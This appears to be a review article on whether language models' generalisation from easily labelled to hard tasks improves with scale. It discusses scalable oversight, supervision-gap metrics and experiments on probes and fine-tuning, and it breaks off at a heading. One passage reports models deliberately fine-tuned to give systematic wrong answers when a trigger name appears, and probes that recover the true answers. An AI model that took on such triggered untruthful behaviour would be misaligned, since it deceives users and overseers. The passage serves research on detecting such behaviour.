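# Does generalisation from easy to hard tasks improve with model scale?

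## What the question means and how an answer is measured

Easy-to-hard generalisation is a model's performance on hard tasks when its task-specific training used only easy ones. For example, a developer might train a language model on school physics questions, which any teacher can answer, then use it on research physics, where right answers are scarce and expensive. If this works well, people can get good behaviour from AI systems on tasks they cannot label themselves. If it works only when the hard tasks are slightly harder than the training tasks, they need another way to supervise the rest. Researchers have studied how well it works and whether it improves with model scale, which means either the number of parameters in a model (the adjustable numbers that training sets) or the amount of computation used to pretrain it.

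The question arises because labels get worse as tasks get harder. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites specialised physics problems on which PhD holders and doctoral students make errors up to 40% of the time, although the problems have objective answers. Hard data is also scarce. The science questions the study drew from one standard benchmark included 1,143 at high-school level and only 603 at college level. Humans cannot judge some outputs at all. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Nobody can say with confidence whether such code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. The general problem of giving a model a good training signal when its outputs are difficult to assess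 is called scalable oversight.

In an interview, AXRP's *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Peter Hase explained why the question matters in practice. Someone who can supervise a model on some things but not others wants to know in advance how effective the partial supervision will be. If a developer learns that it is about half as effective as proper supervision, they can decide whether to deploy the model where nobody will check its work.

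### Where easy training enters

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a small, task-specific dataset. An alternative that takes less compute is to put a few worked examples in the prompt. These in-context examples don't change the model's parameters, but they influence its answers, and Hase and colleagues count them as a form of training. A model that gets neither fine-tuning nor examples answers "zero-shot", and its score on the hard tasks is the zero-shot baseline.

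Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard way to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. People read pairs of answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers then train another model, called the reward model, to predict those choices. In the version that Burns and colleagues describe, the reward model gives each answer a score r and estimates the probability that people prefer answer B to answer A as σ(r_B − r_A), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, and a much higher score for B gives nearly 100%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy, the model that produces the answers, so that its answers get higher scores. The reward model takes the place of the human judge and can score far more answers than people could read.

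Reward models for mathematics and similar work come in two main types. An outcome reward model predicts whether a whole solution is correct, and a process reward model predicts whether each step is correct.

A developer can try easy-to-hard generalisation with either the policy or the reward model. They can train the policy on easy tasks and hope that it solves hard ones, or train the reward model on easy tasks and hope that it can evaluate attempts at hard ones. If it can, the reward model can supply the training signal that people cannot. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried the second approach in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, using competition mathematics problems graded from level 1 to level 5. They trained reward models on levels 1 to 3 and applied them to solutions at levels 4 and 5. Their intuition was that "evaluation is easier than generation", so a reward model might generalise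 to harder problems where a policy would not.

There is a reasonable argument that scale should help with both. Burns and colleagues point out that a strong pretrained model may already have good internal representations of the task, so supervision only has to elicit an ability, not create it. Hase and colleagues explain their own results in a similar way. If so, a bigger model has more to elicit, and a few easy examples may be enough to bring it out. But people also give bigger models harder work, so the gap between what people can label and what the models do may grow at least as fast as the models' ability to generalise across it.

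### Hard to solve, hard to evaluate

Sun and colleagues gave the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of open questions in mathematics, as examples of hard tasks for which nobody could supply solutions. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, has since been solved, and it was hard in only one of the two senses that matter here.

Finding a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was extremely difficult; mathematicians had tried since 1859. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released one that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released no written version because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. No referee could have read that many, but the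 maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes how the proof was checked. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib states it, and several separately written proof checkers accepted the result. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a further run in which all 175,187 files compiled and a second, independent checker found no errors in 1,484,729 declarations. Human judgement was needed only to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted that statement as part of Mathlib.

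Torres also records that on the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several readers, with help from AI models, had reported problems in it. Both documents concern the same theorem, so it was equally hard to solve in each case, but the difficulty of evaluating the answer depended on its form.

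Easy-to-hard generalisation is useful but not essential where answers can be checked mechanically, because developers can train directly on the hard tasks and use the check to assign rewards. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the usual checks, in which a program compares the model's final answer with a known one or runs the model's code against tests. It also notes that somebody has to provide the answer or the tests for each new task. This gets expensive in expert domains, and open-ended tasks may have several valid responses depending on the context.

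Research plans and advice on tax policy can't be checked automatically the way Lean checks a proof. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) place tasks on a spectrum from crisp, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, to fuzzy, where they may not. Fuzziness alone is manageable. For example, people label pictures of buses well even though they find it hard to define what makes something a picture of a bus. Supervision is harder on what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement makes systematic errors. The paper gives the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed to carry light. A reward model trained on those physicists' approval would have learnt to reward answers that assumed the aether existed. Hiring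 more of them as labellers would not have helped, because they shared the mistake.

These are the tasks for which people most need a reward model that generalises from easier cases, but they are also where the intuition of Sun and colleagues has the least support. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes how the gap between finding an answer and checking it is familiar to computer scientists from the P-versus-NP problem, and to psychologists from the difference between recalling a fact and recognising it. But it also acknowledges work on tasks where models are better at generating answers than verifying them. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measured how much models gain from verifying their own answers. Small models, including Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, gained nothing under nearly all the methods tried. With certain methods, the relative gain rose steadily with pretraining computation. This gives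 some reason to expect larger models to be better judges, though testing a model on its own answers is different from testing a reward model that has seen only easy problems.

### The two ratios

Measuring generalisation to hard tasks requires correct answers to those tasks, but the tasks of real interest have no known correct answers. Experimenters therefore use tasks that people have already labelled, withhold the hard labels during training, and then use them to score the result. These tasks are an imperfect substitute. Burns and colleagues note that pretraining text contains plenty of human work at the level of the "hard" tasks, which may make such abilities easier to elicit than superhuman ones would be. Hase and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to questions, such as unsolved scientific ones, for which almost no amount of human effort would produce reliable labels.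 Bowkis and colleagues point out that if nobody can evaluate performance on the true task, nobody can directly measure generalisation to it. Every figure on this topic therefore comes from tasks that people can evaluate with enough effort, and conclusions about tasks beyond these are extrapolations.

Experimenters also have to decide what counts as hard. Some use human difficulty, such as school grade or the rating of a chess puzzle. Others use model difficulty, inferred from which models get an item right. They sometimes estimate this with item response theory, a statistical method from exam design. The choice matters because puzzles that people find easy can be hard for models, and vice versa.

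With hard test questions in hand, Hase and colleagues compare three versions of the same model. One has had no training on the task, one has trained on easy data, and one has trained on the same amount of hard data. All three take the hard test, and the results go into a ratio:

supervision gap recovered = (easy − zero-shot) / (hard − zero-shot)

A value of 100% means easy data helped as much as hard data. Zero means easy data did not improve on what the model could already do, and a negative value means it made the model worse.

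Burns and colleagues use a ratio that looks much the same but answers another question. They study weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from the flawed labels of a weaker one and does better than its supervisor. The weak model plays the part of people supervising something smarter than themselves. Their measure is

performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

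where "weak" is the supervisor's own score, "weak-to-strong" is the score of the strong model after training on the supervisor's labels, and the strong ceiling is what the strong model scores after training on correct labels.

The top of the scale is nearly the same in both, but the bottom differs for a reason Hase explained in the AXRP interview. Burns and colleagues assume that the alternative to supervising a superhuman system is for people to do the job themselves, so their floor is the weak supervisor's performance. Hase and colleagues assume that the alternative is to use the strong model without supervision, so their floor is that model's unsupervised performance. This floor is often higher, since pretrained models sometimes beat laypeople without task-specific training.

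The performance gap recovered can change sign depending on which score is used as the floor. Suppose, in a made-up case, that a weak supervisor scores 40, a strong model trained on its labels scores 55, and the ceiling is 70. With the weak supervisor's score as the floor, the strong model recovers 15/30, or 50%, of the gap. But if the strong model would have scored 60 zero-shot, the training made it worse, and using the zero-shot score as the floor gives −50%. Burns and colleagues found something similar on chess puzzles, where some strong models trained on labels from much weaker supervisors scored below their own zero-shot performance.

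The supervision gap also has a weakness at its upper end, because the "hard training" score comes from only a small amount of hard data. Hase and colleagues had so few hard examples that they fine-tuned on only 160 and used ten or fewer in prompts, keeping the rest for testing. A developer with ten thousand expert-labelled problems might reach a much higher score, and the easy data would then recover a smaller share of the gap.

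### Three meanings of "improves with scale"

The claim that easy-to-hard generalisation improves with scale can mean three things: that larger models score higher on hard tasks after training on easy ones (accuracy), that they recover a larger share of the performance that training on hard tasks would have given them (share), or that they bridge a wider gap in difficulty between the training and test tasks (reach). A study can find an improvement in any one of these without the others.

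The following numbers are invented. A small and a large model take the same hard test, scored out of 100.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 30 | 60 |
| After easy training | 38 | 64 |
| After hard training | 40 | 65 |
| Gain of easy training over zero-shot | 8 | 4 |
| Shortfall against hard training | 2 | 1 |
| Supervision gap recovered | 8/10 = 80% | 4/5 = 80% |

The four measures in this table support different conclusions, all of them true. Accuracy after easy training rises from 38 to 64, a large improvement, while the share does not change. The gain from easy training halves, and so does the shortfall from lacking hard labels.

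Rearranging the formula shows where the improvement came from:

easy = zero-shot + share × (hard − zero-shot)

For the small model that is 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 38, and for the large one 60 + 0.8 × 5 = 64. The zero-shot term rose by 30 points and the training term fell by 4, so pretraining accounts for more than all of the 26-point improvement. It would be odd to credit the improvement to better generalisation from the easy examples. The distinction doesn't matter to a user who just wants more hard problems solved.

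Real models need not follow this pattern. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) tested models under distribution shift, where the test data differ systematically from the training data. On the shifts that the paper classes as extreme, the zero-shot score, the score after training on the source data, and the score after training on the target data all rose with scale. The score after source training rose faster than the zero-shot score, so the gain from training widened with scale, whereas it shrinks in the invented table. This does not determine how the share changed, because the share also depends on how fast the target-trained score rose. On a second group of shifts, designed to probe for particular failures, generalisation did not improve with scale on average.

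Measuring reach requires a different experiment, in which a researcher varies the distance between training and test difficulty and repeats the series at several model sizes. The researcher could set a standard, such as recovering 80% of the supervision gap, and find how many school grades below the test the training data can be with the model still meeting that standard. If the limit is two grades for a small model and five for a large one, reach has improved with scale.

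Hase and colleagues varied model size and the difficulty gap separately. They compared models from 7 to 70 billion parameters at one fixed difficulty gap, high school to college. They then widened the gap by going down to third-grade questions, but only with models of around 70 billion parameters. Their finding that the share stays roughly level across sizes therefore doesn't show whether reach changes with size. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) finds that generalisation weakens as the difficulty gap widens, but this leaves open whether it weakens more slowly in larger models. Reach is the closest of the three to the worry behind scalable oversight, because people will keep labelling tasks of about the same difficulty while models move on to harder ones.

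### When hard training adds only a point

When the gap between zero-shot and hard-training scores is small, a slight change in the easy-training score greatly changes the percentage of the gap recovered. Suppose a large model scores 60 zero-shot, 61 after hard training and 60.8 after easy training, so that easy training recovers 80% of the gap. If the easy-training score were half a point lower, the figure would be 30%, and if it were half a point higher, 130%. For the small model in the table, where hard training added ten points, the same half-point would change the figure by five percentage points.

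A difference of half a percentage point is well within the noise of an ordinary test. On 600 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 60% will score at least two points above or below that about a third of the time. Giving every version of the model the same questions cancels part of that noise.

The formula can be misleading when hard training does not help. If the zero-shot score is 60, and easy training lowers it to 58 and hard training to 59, the formula gives (−2)/(−1), or 200%, which looks like an excellent result even though both kinds of training made the model worse.

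The published estimates of the supervision gap recovered vary widely in precision. On grade-school science questions, with 1,588 hard test items, Hase and colleagues put it at 0.96, plus or minus 0.10, for a 70-billion-parameter model given examples in its prompt. For college-level questions the estimate was almost the same, 0.97, but the margin was 0.59. For trivia questions that require several steps of reasoning it was 0.72, plus or minus 0.93, a range that includes both no benefit from easy training and a comfortable advantage over hard training. They compared model sizes on the college-level questions, where the margins are wide enough that a flat trend could hide a fairly large rise or fall.

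This problem probably gets worse with scale. Burns and colleagues found that zero-shot accuracy improves drastically in larger models, so the gap between the zero-shot floor and the hard-trained ceiling may shrink. The ratio would then be least reliable for the largest models, which people most want to know about.

Sun and colleagues reported plain accuracy on the test set instead of either ratio, for a related reason. In their experiments, models trained only on easy problems sometimes beat models trained on problems of every difficulty, particularly after reinforcement learning, so the score from training on every difficulty was not an upper limit. A reader who has the zero-shot, easy-trained and hard-trained scores and the number of test questions can work out either the gain or the share and see how much of it could be noise, which is not possible from a percentage alone.

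## Fine-tuning on questions that people find easy

Hase and colleagues found that training on easy questions usually gave a model 70 to 100% of the benefit of training on hard ones. Their main results come from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, an open model that Meta released in 2023.

They used four sets of questions. ARC contains US school science questions for grades 3 to 8. MMLU-STEM-5 is a selection from MMLU, a standard benchmark of exam questions, and covers maths, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science at high-school and college level. StrategyQA contains yes/no trivia questions that require several facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. GSM8k contains grade-school maths word problems, for which the model has to produce an answer instead of choosing from a list.

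A question can be hard in many ways, so the study used seven measures of difficulty. Six were human measures: the school grade, an expert's rating, the type of thinking required (from remembering a fact up to evaluating a claim), the length of the question, the length of the answer, and the number of reasoning steps in a solution written by a person. For the seventh, several models of about 7 billion parameters answered each question, and a question counted as harder if they gave the right answer less probability. The measures correlated only weakly with one another. Still, Llama-2 scored lower on harder questions by nearly every measure, which is some evidence that the measures capture real differences in difficulty.

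They used the training questions in three ways. One was to put eight or ten of them, with answers, in the prompt. Another was to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that picks an answer from the model's internal activations and leaves the model unchanged. They also fine-tuned with QLoRA, which saves memory by compressing the model and training only a small set of added weights. The probe and QLoRA each got 160 training questions. They ran each method five times with different random training questions.

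The table shows the results of putting examples in the prompt. The two score columns cover questions of every difficulty and use randomly chosen examples. The last column covers only the hard questions and compares easy examples with hard ones.

| Dataset | Easy | Hard | Zero-shot score | Score with examples | Supervision gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 85.9% | 91.8% | 96% ± 10 |
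| MMLU-STEM-5 | High school | College | 48.3% | 56.8% | 97% ± 59 |
| StrategyQA | 1–2 facts | 4–5 facts | 62.4% | 72.9% | 72% ± 93 |
| GSM8k | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 4.8% | 56.2% | 79% ± 60 |

The ARC result held up when the same questions were split by expert rating (98% recovery) or by type of thinking (100%), but "hard" in ARC means eighth-grade science. Hase and colleagues also describe their results on the other datasets as statistically significant, but the p-value against a recovery of zero was 0.08 for both MMLU and StrategyQA, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The estimates are more precise if the test includes questions of every difficulty (MMLU recovery becomes 100%, plus or minus 27), but then much of the test is no longer hard. Fine-tuning with QLoRA gave similar recovery except on GSM8k, where training on easy problems prepared the model less well for hard ones.

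### What a label costs

If easy data is nearly as good as hard data, a developer may do better to buy easy data, because the same money buys more of it. Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, trained linear probes on 10 to 320 questions, and compared training sets of equal cost, such as 40 easy questions against 20 hard ones. The easy set gave the higher score on hard questions more often than not. They based the two-to-one cost ratio on MMLU-STEM-5 having about twice as many high-school questions as college ones, which is weak evidence of what labels cost.

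They also assumed that hard labels are wrong twice as often as easy ones. On MMLU, training on easy questions did better than training on hard ones once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. These error rates are realistic, since experts' estimated accuracy is about 90% on MMLU and at most 72% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. However, the simulated errors came at a fixed rate, whereas real labellers get particular kinds of question wrong. Burns and colleagues note that such systematic errors are much harder to deal with than evenly spread ones.

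Both experiments used linear probes, and on MMLU the probes did worse than a prompt with ten examples (53.0% against 56.8%). Almost any developer can afford ten correct college-level answers, so the cost of labelling hard questions matters mainly when a model needs hundreds or thousands of labels.

The number of examples a model needs seems to depend on its size. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) fine-tuned models to judge whether answers to MMLU questions were right. Training on 256 or 1,024 correct labels did not reliably elicit the knowledge of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, but it elicited most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with only ten examples, though OpenAI had already trained it to follow instructions, which makes the comparison unfair. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence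 that larger models need fewer examples. They varied the number and accuracy of the labels but not the difficulty of the questions, so the result concerns how much supervision models need, not how well they generalise from easy questions to hard ones.

### Three sizes of Llama-2

Hase and colleagues tested scaling on one dataset and one family of models. They gave Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters ten example questions from MMLU-STEM-5, at either high-school or college level, and tested each model on college questions. The supervision gap recovered was near 100% at all three sizes.

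Accuracy on MMLU after training on easy examples improves with scale, because larger Llama-2 models start out more accurate and easy examples worked about as well as hard ones at each size. The share of the gain from hard examples that easy examples recover shows no trend, but it had no room to rise because it was already near the maximum for the smallest model. The test could only have detected a decline, and there was none over a tenfold range of sizes, which is mildly reassuring if the worry is that easy supervision stops working as models grow.

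In *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data*, a summary for the Allen Institute for AI, Hase (2024) predicted that as models become more capable, training on easy data will continue to be about as good as training on hard data "in settings like these". The qualification matters because the setting was a fixed step from high school to college.

### From third grade to college

To test larger jumps in difficulty, Hase and colleagues kept the college questions as the test and took the examples from ARC. The largest Llama-2 recovered 74% of the supervision gap with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples.

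It's surprising that third-grade science helps with college physics. The decline in performance as the training examples get easier is harder to interpret. High-school examples recovered about 97% of the gap, but they came from MMLU, like the test questions, so the drop from 97% to 74% reflects a change in both difficulty and dataset. The drop from 74% to 57% is a cleaner comparison because both sets of examples came from ARC, but it is small in absolute terms. On the full MMLU-STEM-5 set, ten examples raised Llama-2's score by 8.5 points. If the gap on the college questions is about as wide, the drop is about 1.5 points of accuracy, or about nine of the 603 questions.

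In *Easy2Hard-Bench*, Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) criticised these difficulty levels as too coarse and built finer ones from human performance data. For maths competitions they used the percentage of students who solved each problem, and for chess puzzles the results of players with known ratings. They split the training problems into seven bands of difficulty, fine-tuned a separate model on each band, and tested every model on problems from the whole range.

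Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo on competition maths helped mainly when the training and test problems were about equally difficult. A much smaller model, a version of GPT-2 retrained on chess games, generalised across a wider range of difficulty. Ding and colleagues suspect that large language models in general struggle to generalise across difficulty levels with ordinary fine-tuning. But their two models differed in task, pretraining and input format as well as in size, so the comparison is weak evidence about scale. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* reports that the benefit also shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, at every model size tested, with difficulty inferred from models instead of people.

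### Easy and hard chess puzzles

Burns and colleagues ran a larger experiment on chess puzzles, using models from the GPT-4 family. The puzzles came from Lichess, a website that gives each puzzle an Elo rating as though it were a player. The rating rises when someone fails to solve the puzzle and falls when someone solves it. Burns and colleagues made six easy training sets, with maximum ratings from 800 to 1300, and counted puzzles rated 2000 or more as hard. Each training set had 50,000 puzzles, except the one with the lowest maximum, for which only 25,000 were available.

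Training on easy puzzles raised average accuracy over the whole test set, even when no training puzzle was rated above 800. The improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher. On the hard puzzles, the fine-tuned models did about as well as they had zero-shot, or slightly worse. If training on hard puzzles helps with them at all, then training on easy ones recovered roughly none of the supervision gap there. Burns and colleagues charted models of several sizes but did not quantify how far up the ratings each model's improvement extended, which would show whether that range grows with scale.

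The ratings are an imperfect measure of difficulty because they describe a whole sequence of moves, and the models had to find only the first. A puzzle with a high rating may therefore have an easy first move. But this would make training on easy puzzles look more effective on hard ones than it really is, so it cannot explain why no gain appeared.

The amount of training is a more likely reason for the contrast with Hase and colleagues' results. Ten examples in a prompt, or 160 for fine-tuning, can show a model what the task is without changing the model much. Fifty thousand easy puzzles can change how it behaves, and Burns and colleagues describe the models as shifting towards doing well on easy puzzles at the expense of hard ones. If that is right, easy data may be safest in small quantities, and the advice to buy more of it because it is cheap would hold only up to a point. None of these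 studies varied the quantity of data and the difficulty gap together on the same task, so this explanation remains a guess.

In a preliminary experiment on language tasks, Burns and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-4 which of two questions was easier and turned its choices into Elo ratings. They then trained models on only the easiest 30% or 50% of questions. The models generalised very well to the hard ones, and accuracy rose more steeply with pretraining computation than in the main weak-to-strong experiments. But while the ratings matched human difficulty levels fairly well on competition maths, they matched poorly on some of the language tasks, where GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder even when the extra text made them easier. If the "easy" set contained many hard questions, the models had not trained on easy data alone, and good results would be unsurprising.

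### Knowledge that is already there

Ten school questions cannot teach a model college physics, so they probably elicit knowledge the model already has. Hase and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model has some internal representation of whether a statement is true, and that a few examples get it to use that representation when answering. Such a representation should work the same way for easy and hard questions. This would also explain why the small networks in earlier research, which had learnt far less in pretraining, struggled to generalise to harder problems.

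Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was Bob. In arithmetic, for instance, a model with Bob in its prompt accepted sums whose first digit was one too high. They then trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The model's own answers to those hard questions were untruthful, but the best kind of probe recovered 75% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance.

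That share rose with the capability of the underlying model, across sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The Llama-2 test left no room for such a rise, although the floor here is a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers rather than a zero-shot score. An important difference from the real problem is that the experimenters had good reason to think the model held the right answers, because the fine-tuning had used correct labels whenever Alice was in the prompt. With an unsolved scientific question, nobody knows whether the model has an answer to elicit.

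*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a way to fine-tune a model without human labels. The model generates its own training labels by searching for a set that is consistent and in which each label is predictable from the others. An assistant built this way from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored about as well on average as one trained with production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. This supports the view that fine-tuning mostly brings out existing abilities. If a model can do this well with its own labels, the zero-shot score is too low a baseline for judging what human labels on easy questions add.

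### Answer format and contamination

The examples seem to do more than show the model what an answer should look like. Hase and colleagues tested this with trivial questions in the same format, such as what colour the sky is on a sunny day. Scores on hard questions still varied with the difficulty of the examples, and in three of four comparisons, the best set of real examples beat the others by a statistically significant margin. The drop from eighth-grade to third-grade examples is further evidence, since those prompts also share a format.

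This shows that format is not the whole explanation, but it may still be a large part of it, particularly on GSM8k, where the test was not run. Llama-2 solved 4.8% of GSM8k problems zero-shot and 56.2% after eight worked examples. Eight examples cannot have taught it arithmetic, so the low zero-shot score probably reflects a prompt that failed to get usable answers. A low starting score inflates the share of the gap between zero-shot and hard-example performance that easy examples recover. On the hard problems, Llama-2 scored about 24% after easy examples and 28% after hard ones. If a better prompt had raised the zero-shot score on those problems to 15%, easy examples would have recovered about two thirds of the gap instead of four fifths, and at 20%, less than half.

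On ARC the problem is the opposite. The model already got 86% right zero-shot, so nearly all of its success on the test came from pretraining, and the examples could add only a few points. Subtracting the zero-shot score corrects for this but leaves a small effect.

Hase and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not check whether the test questions had been in the models' pretraining data, so a model might have remembered the answers to hard questions instead of generalising to them. On StrategyQA, Qwen-72B, an open model from Alibaba, scored about 85% on the hard questions with either easy or hard examples, while Llama-2 and Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, never scored above 68%. They concluded that Qwen had probably been trained on StrategyQA, including its worked reasoning.

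If a model memorised test answers during pretraining, easy examples can prompt it to recall them as well as hard ones can, which pushes the supervision gap recovered towards 100%. This could also distort scaling results, because a larger model that had memorised more answers would appear to generalise better. Hase and colleagues recommend using test questions that are private or were written after the model's pretraining data was collected.

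### Newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 use stronger models but also change the training method or the task, so none directly repeats the Llama-2 size comparison. Several are about reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes a strong version of the elicitation claim. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on only 817 maths problems, and it solved 57.1% of problems from AIME, a difficult US school competition. Earlier fine-tuned models had solved 6.5% with about a hundred times as much data. Ye and colleagues argue that the number of examples a model needs depends on what it learnt in pretraining and on the quality of the demonstrations, not on how hard the target task is. But their 817 problems were hard. They chose them from tens of millions, discarding those that strong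 models could solve reliably. They also found that fine-tuning on 500 problems from past AIME papers gave better results than fine-tuning on 500 easier problems.

*ScaleDiff* (2025) found the same with much more data. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model averaged 56.6% on competition problems after training on 192,000 difficult problems, and 53.3% after training on the same number of easy ones. A model sorted the problems, so the labels reflect difficulty for models rather than for people.

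Hard problems also have longer solutions, which may be why training on them helps. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models*, separated length from difficulty by joining easy problems together until the reasoning was as long as for a single hard one. Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters scored 33.3% on AIME 2024 whether each training example contained two easy problems or one hard one. In a similar comparison at 7 billion parameters, the model scored 13.3% after training on the easy but long problems and 10% after training on the hard ones, a difference of one problem out of 30. In a further experiment, they held difficulty constant and lengthened the reasoning in the training examples from 1,500 to 12,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Accuracy on a set of 500 competition problems rose from 87.6% to nearly 93%. If length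 explains most of the advantage of hard data, people could get much of that advantage from problems they are able to check.

*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) tested a wider range of difficulty with on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates its own answers and learns from a teacher model's assessment of them. Training on grade-school problems from GSM8k or on extremely hard problems gave final average scores within two points of each other, and a broad mixture generally did better than both. Even on easy questions, the teacher's assessments could draw on all of its capabilities and so convey more than an easy label does. The result is therefore poor evidence about human supervisors who cannot do the hard task themselves.

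*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the least encouraging of the newer results. They argue that the usual test datasets are too clean, because every question has an answer and truth is the most noticeable difference between answers. They trained linear probes on very easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied them to tasks that lack these properties.

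With Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's judgements of whether political statements were factually correct followed the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. When maths prompts included a character who agreed with one of the solutions, most of the methods tested, including some that use no labels, lost more than ten points of accuracy.

Scale did help with one task, telling safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. The probe trained on easy examples ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 67% of the time with the 8-billion-parameter model and 87% of the time with the 70-billion one, where guessing would give 50%. But the methods were overconfident even with the 70-billion-parameter model. On a mixture of maths solutions and political opinions, they were about as confident about the opinions, which have no correct answer, as about the maths. Someone who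 used such a probe on questions too hard for them to answer could not rely on its confidence to identify which of its judgements might be wrong.

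## Fine-tuning on questions that models find easy

Researchers who count a question as hard if most models get it wrong have found much less generalisation from easy to hard than Hase and colleagues did. This definition of difficulty explains part of the disagreement, but probably not most of it.

### Item response theory

Exam designers use item response theory to estimate how difficult each question is and how able each test-taker is, both at once. In its simplest form, the one-parameter or Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the two:

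P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty. A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on a question of difficulty 2. A stronger model with ability 3 has chances of 95% and 73% on the same two questions.

Researchers estimate these abilities and difficulties from a large table of right and wrong answers, using software to search for the values that best explain it. If every model has answered every question, the one-parameter model ranks the questions in essentially the same order as a count of how many models got each one wrong. It also places the questions on a scale, so the distances between them are meaningful.

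More complex versions add parameters, such as the chance of guessing correctly. These can make the difficulty estimates worse, because the same wrong answers can then be explained in more than one way. One version with four parameters placed questions that no model could answer near the middle of the difficulty scale.

### Ten levels of difficulty

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues ran into that problem in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* and chose the one-parameter model. They used answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that had already tested thousands of open models. They ranked the questions in each of six datasets and split each ranking into ten bins of equal size.

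| Dataset | Content | Models | Questions | Questions per bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 5,611 | 1,170 | 117 |
| GSM8k | Grade-school maths | 5,870 | 1,319 | 132 |
| MATH | Competition maths, hardest level only | 4,437 | 1,324 | 132 |
| BBH | Reasoning tasks that are hard for models | 4,354 | 5,250 | 525 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 4,359 | 12,032 | 1,203 |
| MuSR | Questions about long stories, such as murder mysteries | 4,433 | 756 | 76 |

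They then took seven instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion. They fine-tuned all the parameters of each model on a single bin, with five passes through the data, and tested it on the other nine bins. For each pair of bins they reported the gain or loss against the same model's zero-shot score.

Models improved mostly on questions close in difficulty to their training data. On MMLU-Pro, the 14-billion-parameter model did well on nearby bins after training on the easiest one, but its results got worse quickly from the sixth bin onwards. When training and test questions differed widely in difficulty, accuracy could fall below the zero-shot baseline. Training on the hardest BBH questions also made models worse at easy ones. Training on ARC, however, made almost no difference at any difficulty. On GSM8k, the Qwen models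 generalised moderately well, while the Llama models mostly did not improve.

Larger models scored higher overall, but the pattern of gains was broadly the same from 1 to 14 billion parameters, and the gains did not visibly extend further from the training data in larger models. Kordi and colleagues compared the sizes by looking at heat maps. They did not calculate how many bins away from the training data each model still improved, so they could have missed a modest increase in that distance.

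The ranking of questions seems reliable. Recalculating it from a random quarter of the leaderboard's models gave almost exactly the same order. Two newer Qwen3 models that weren't used in the ranking also did worse on the harder bins. Wrong answer keys can make easy questions look hard, but a manual check of GSM8k's hardest bin found only five wrong keys, affecting less than 4% of its questions. However, the random quarter still included over a thousand models of the same kinds as the rest, and the ranking might be different for a much stronger generation of models.

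### Hard for people, hard for models

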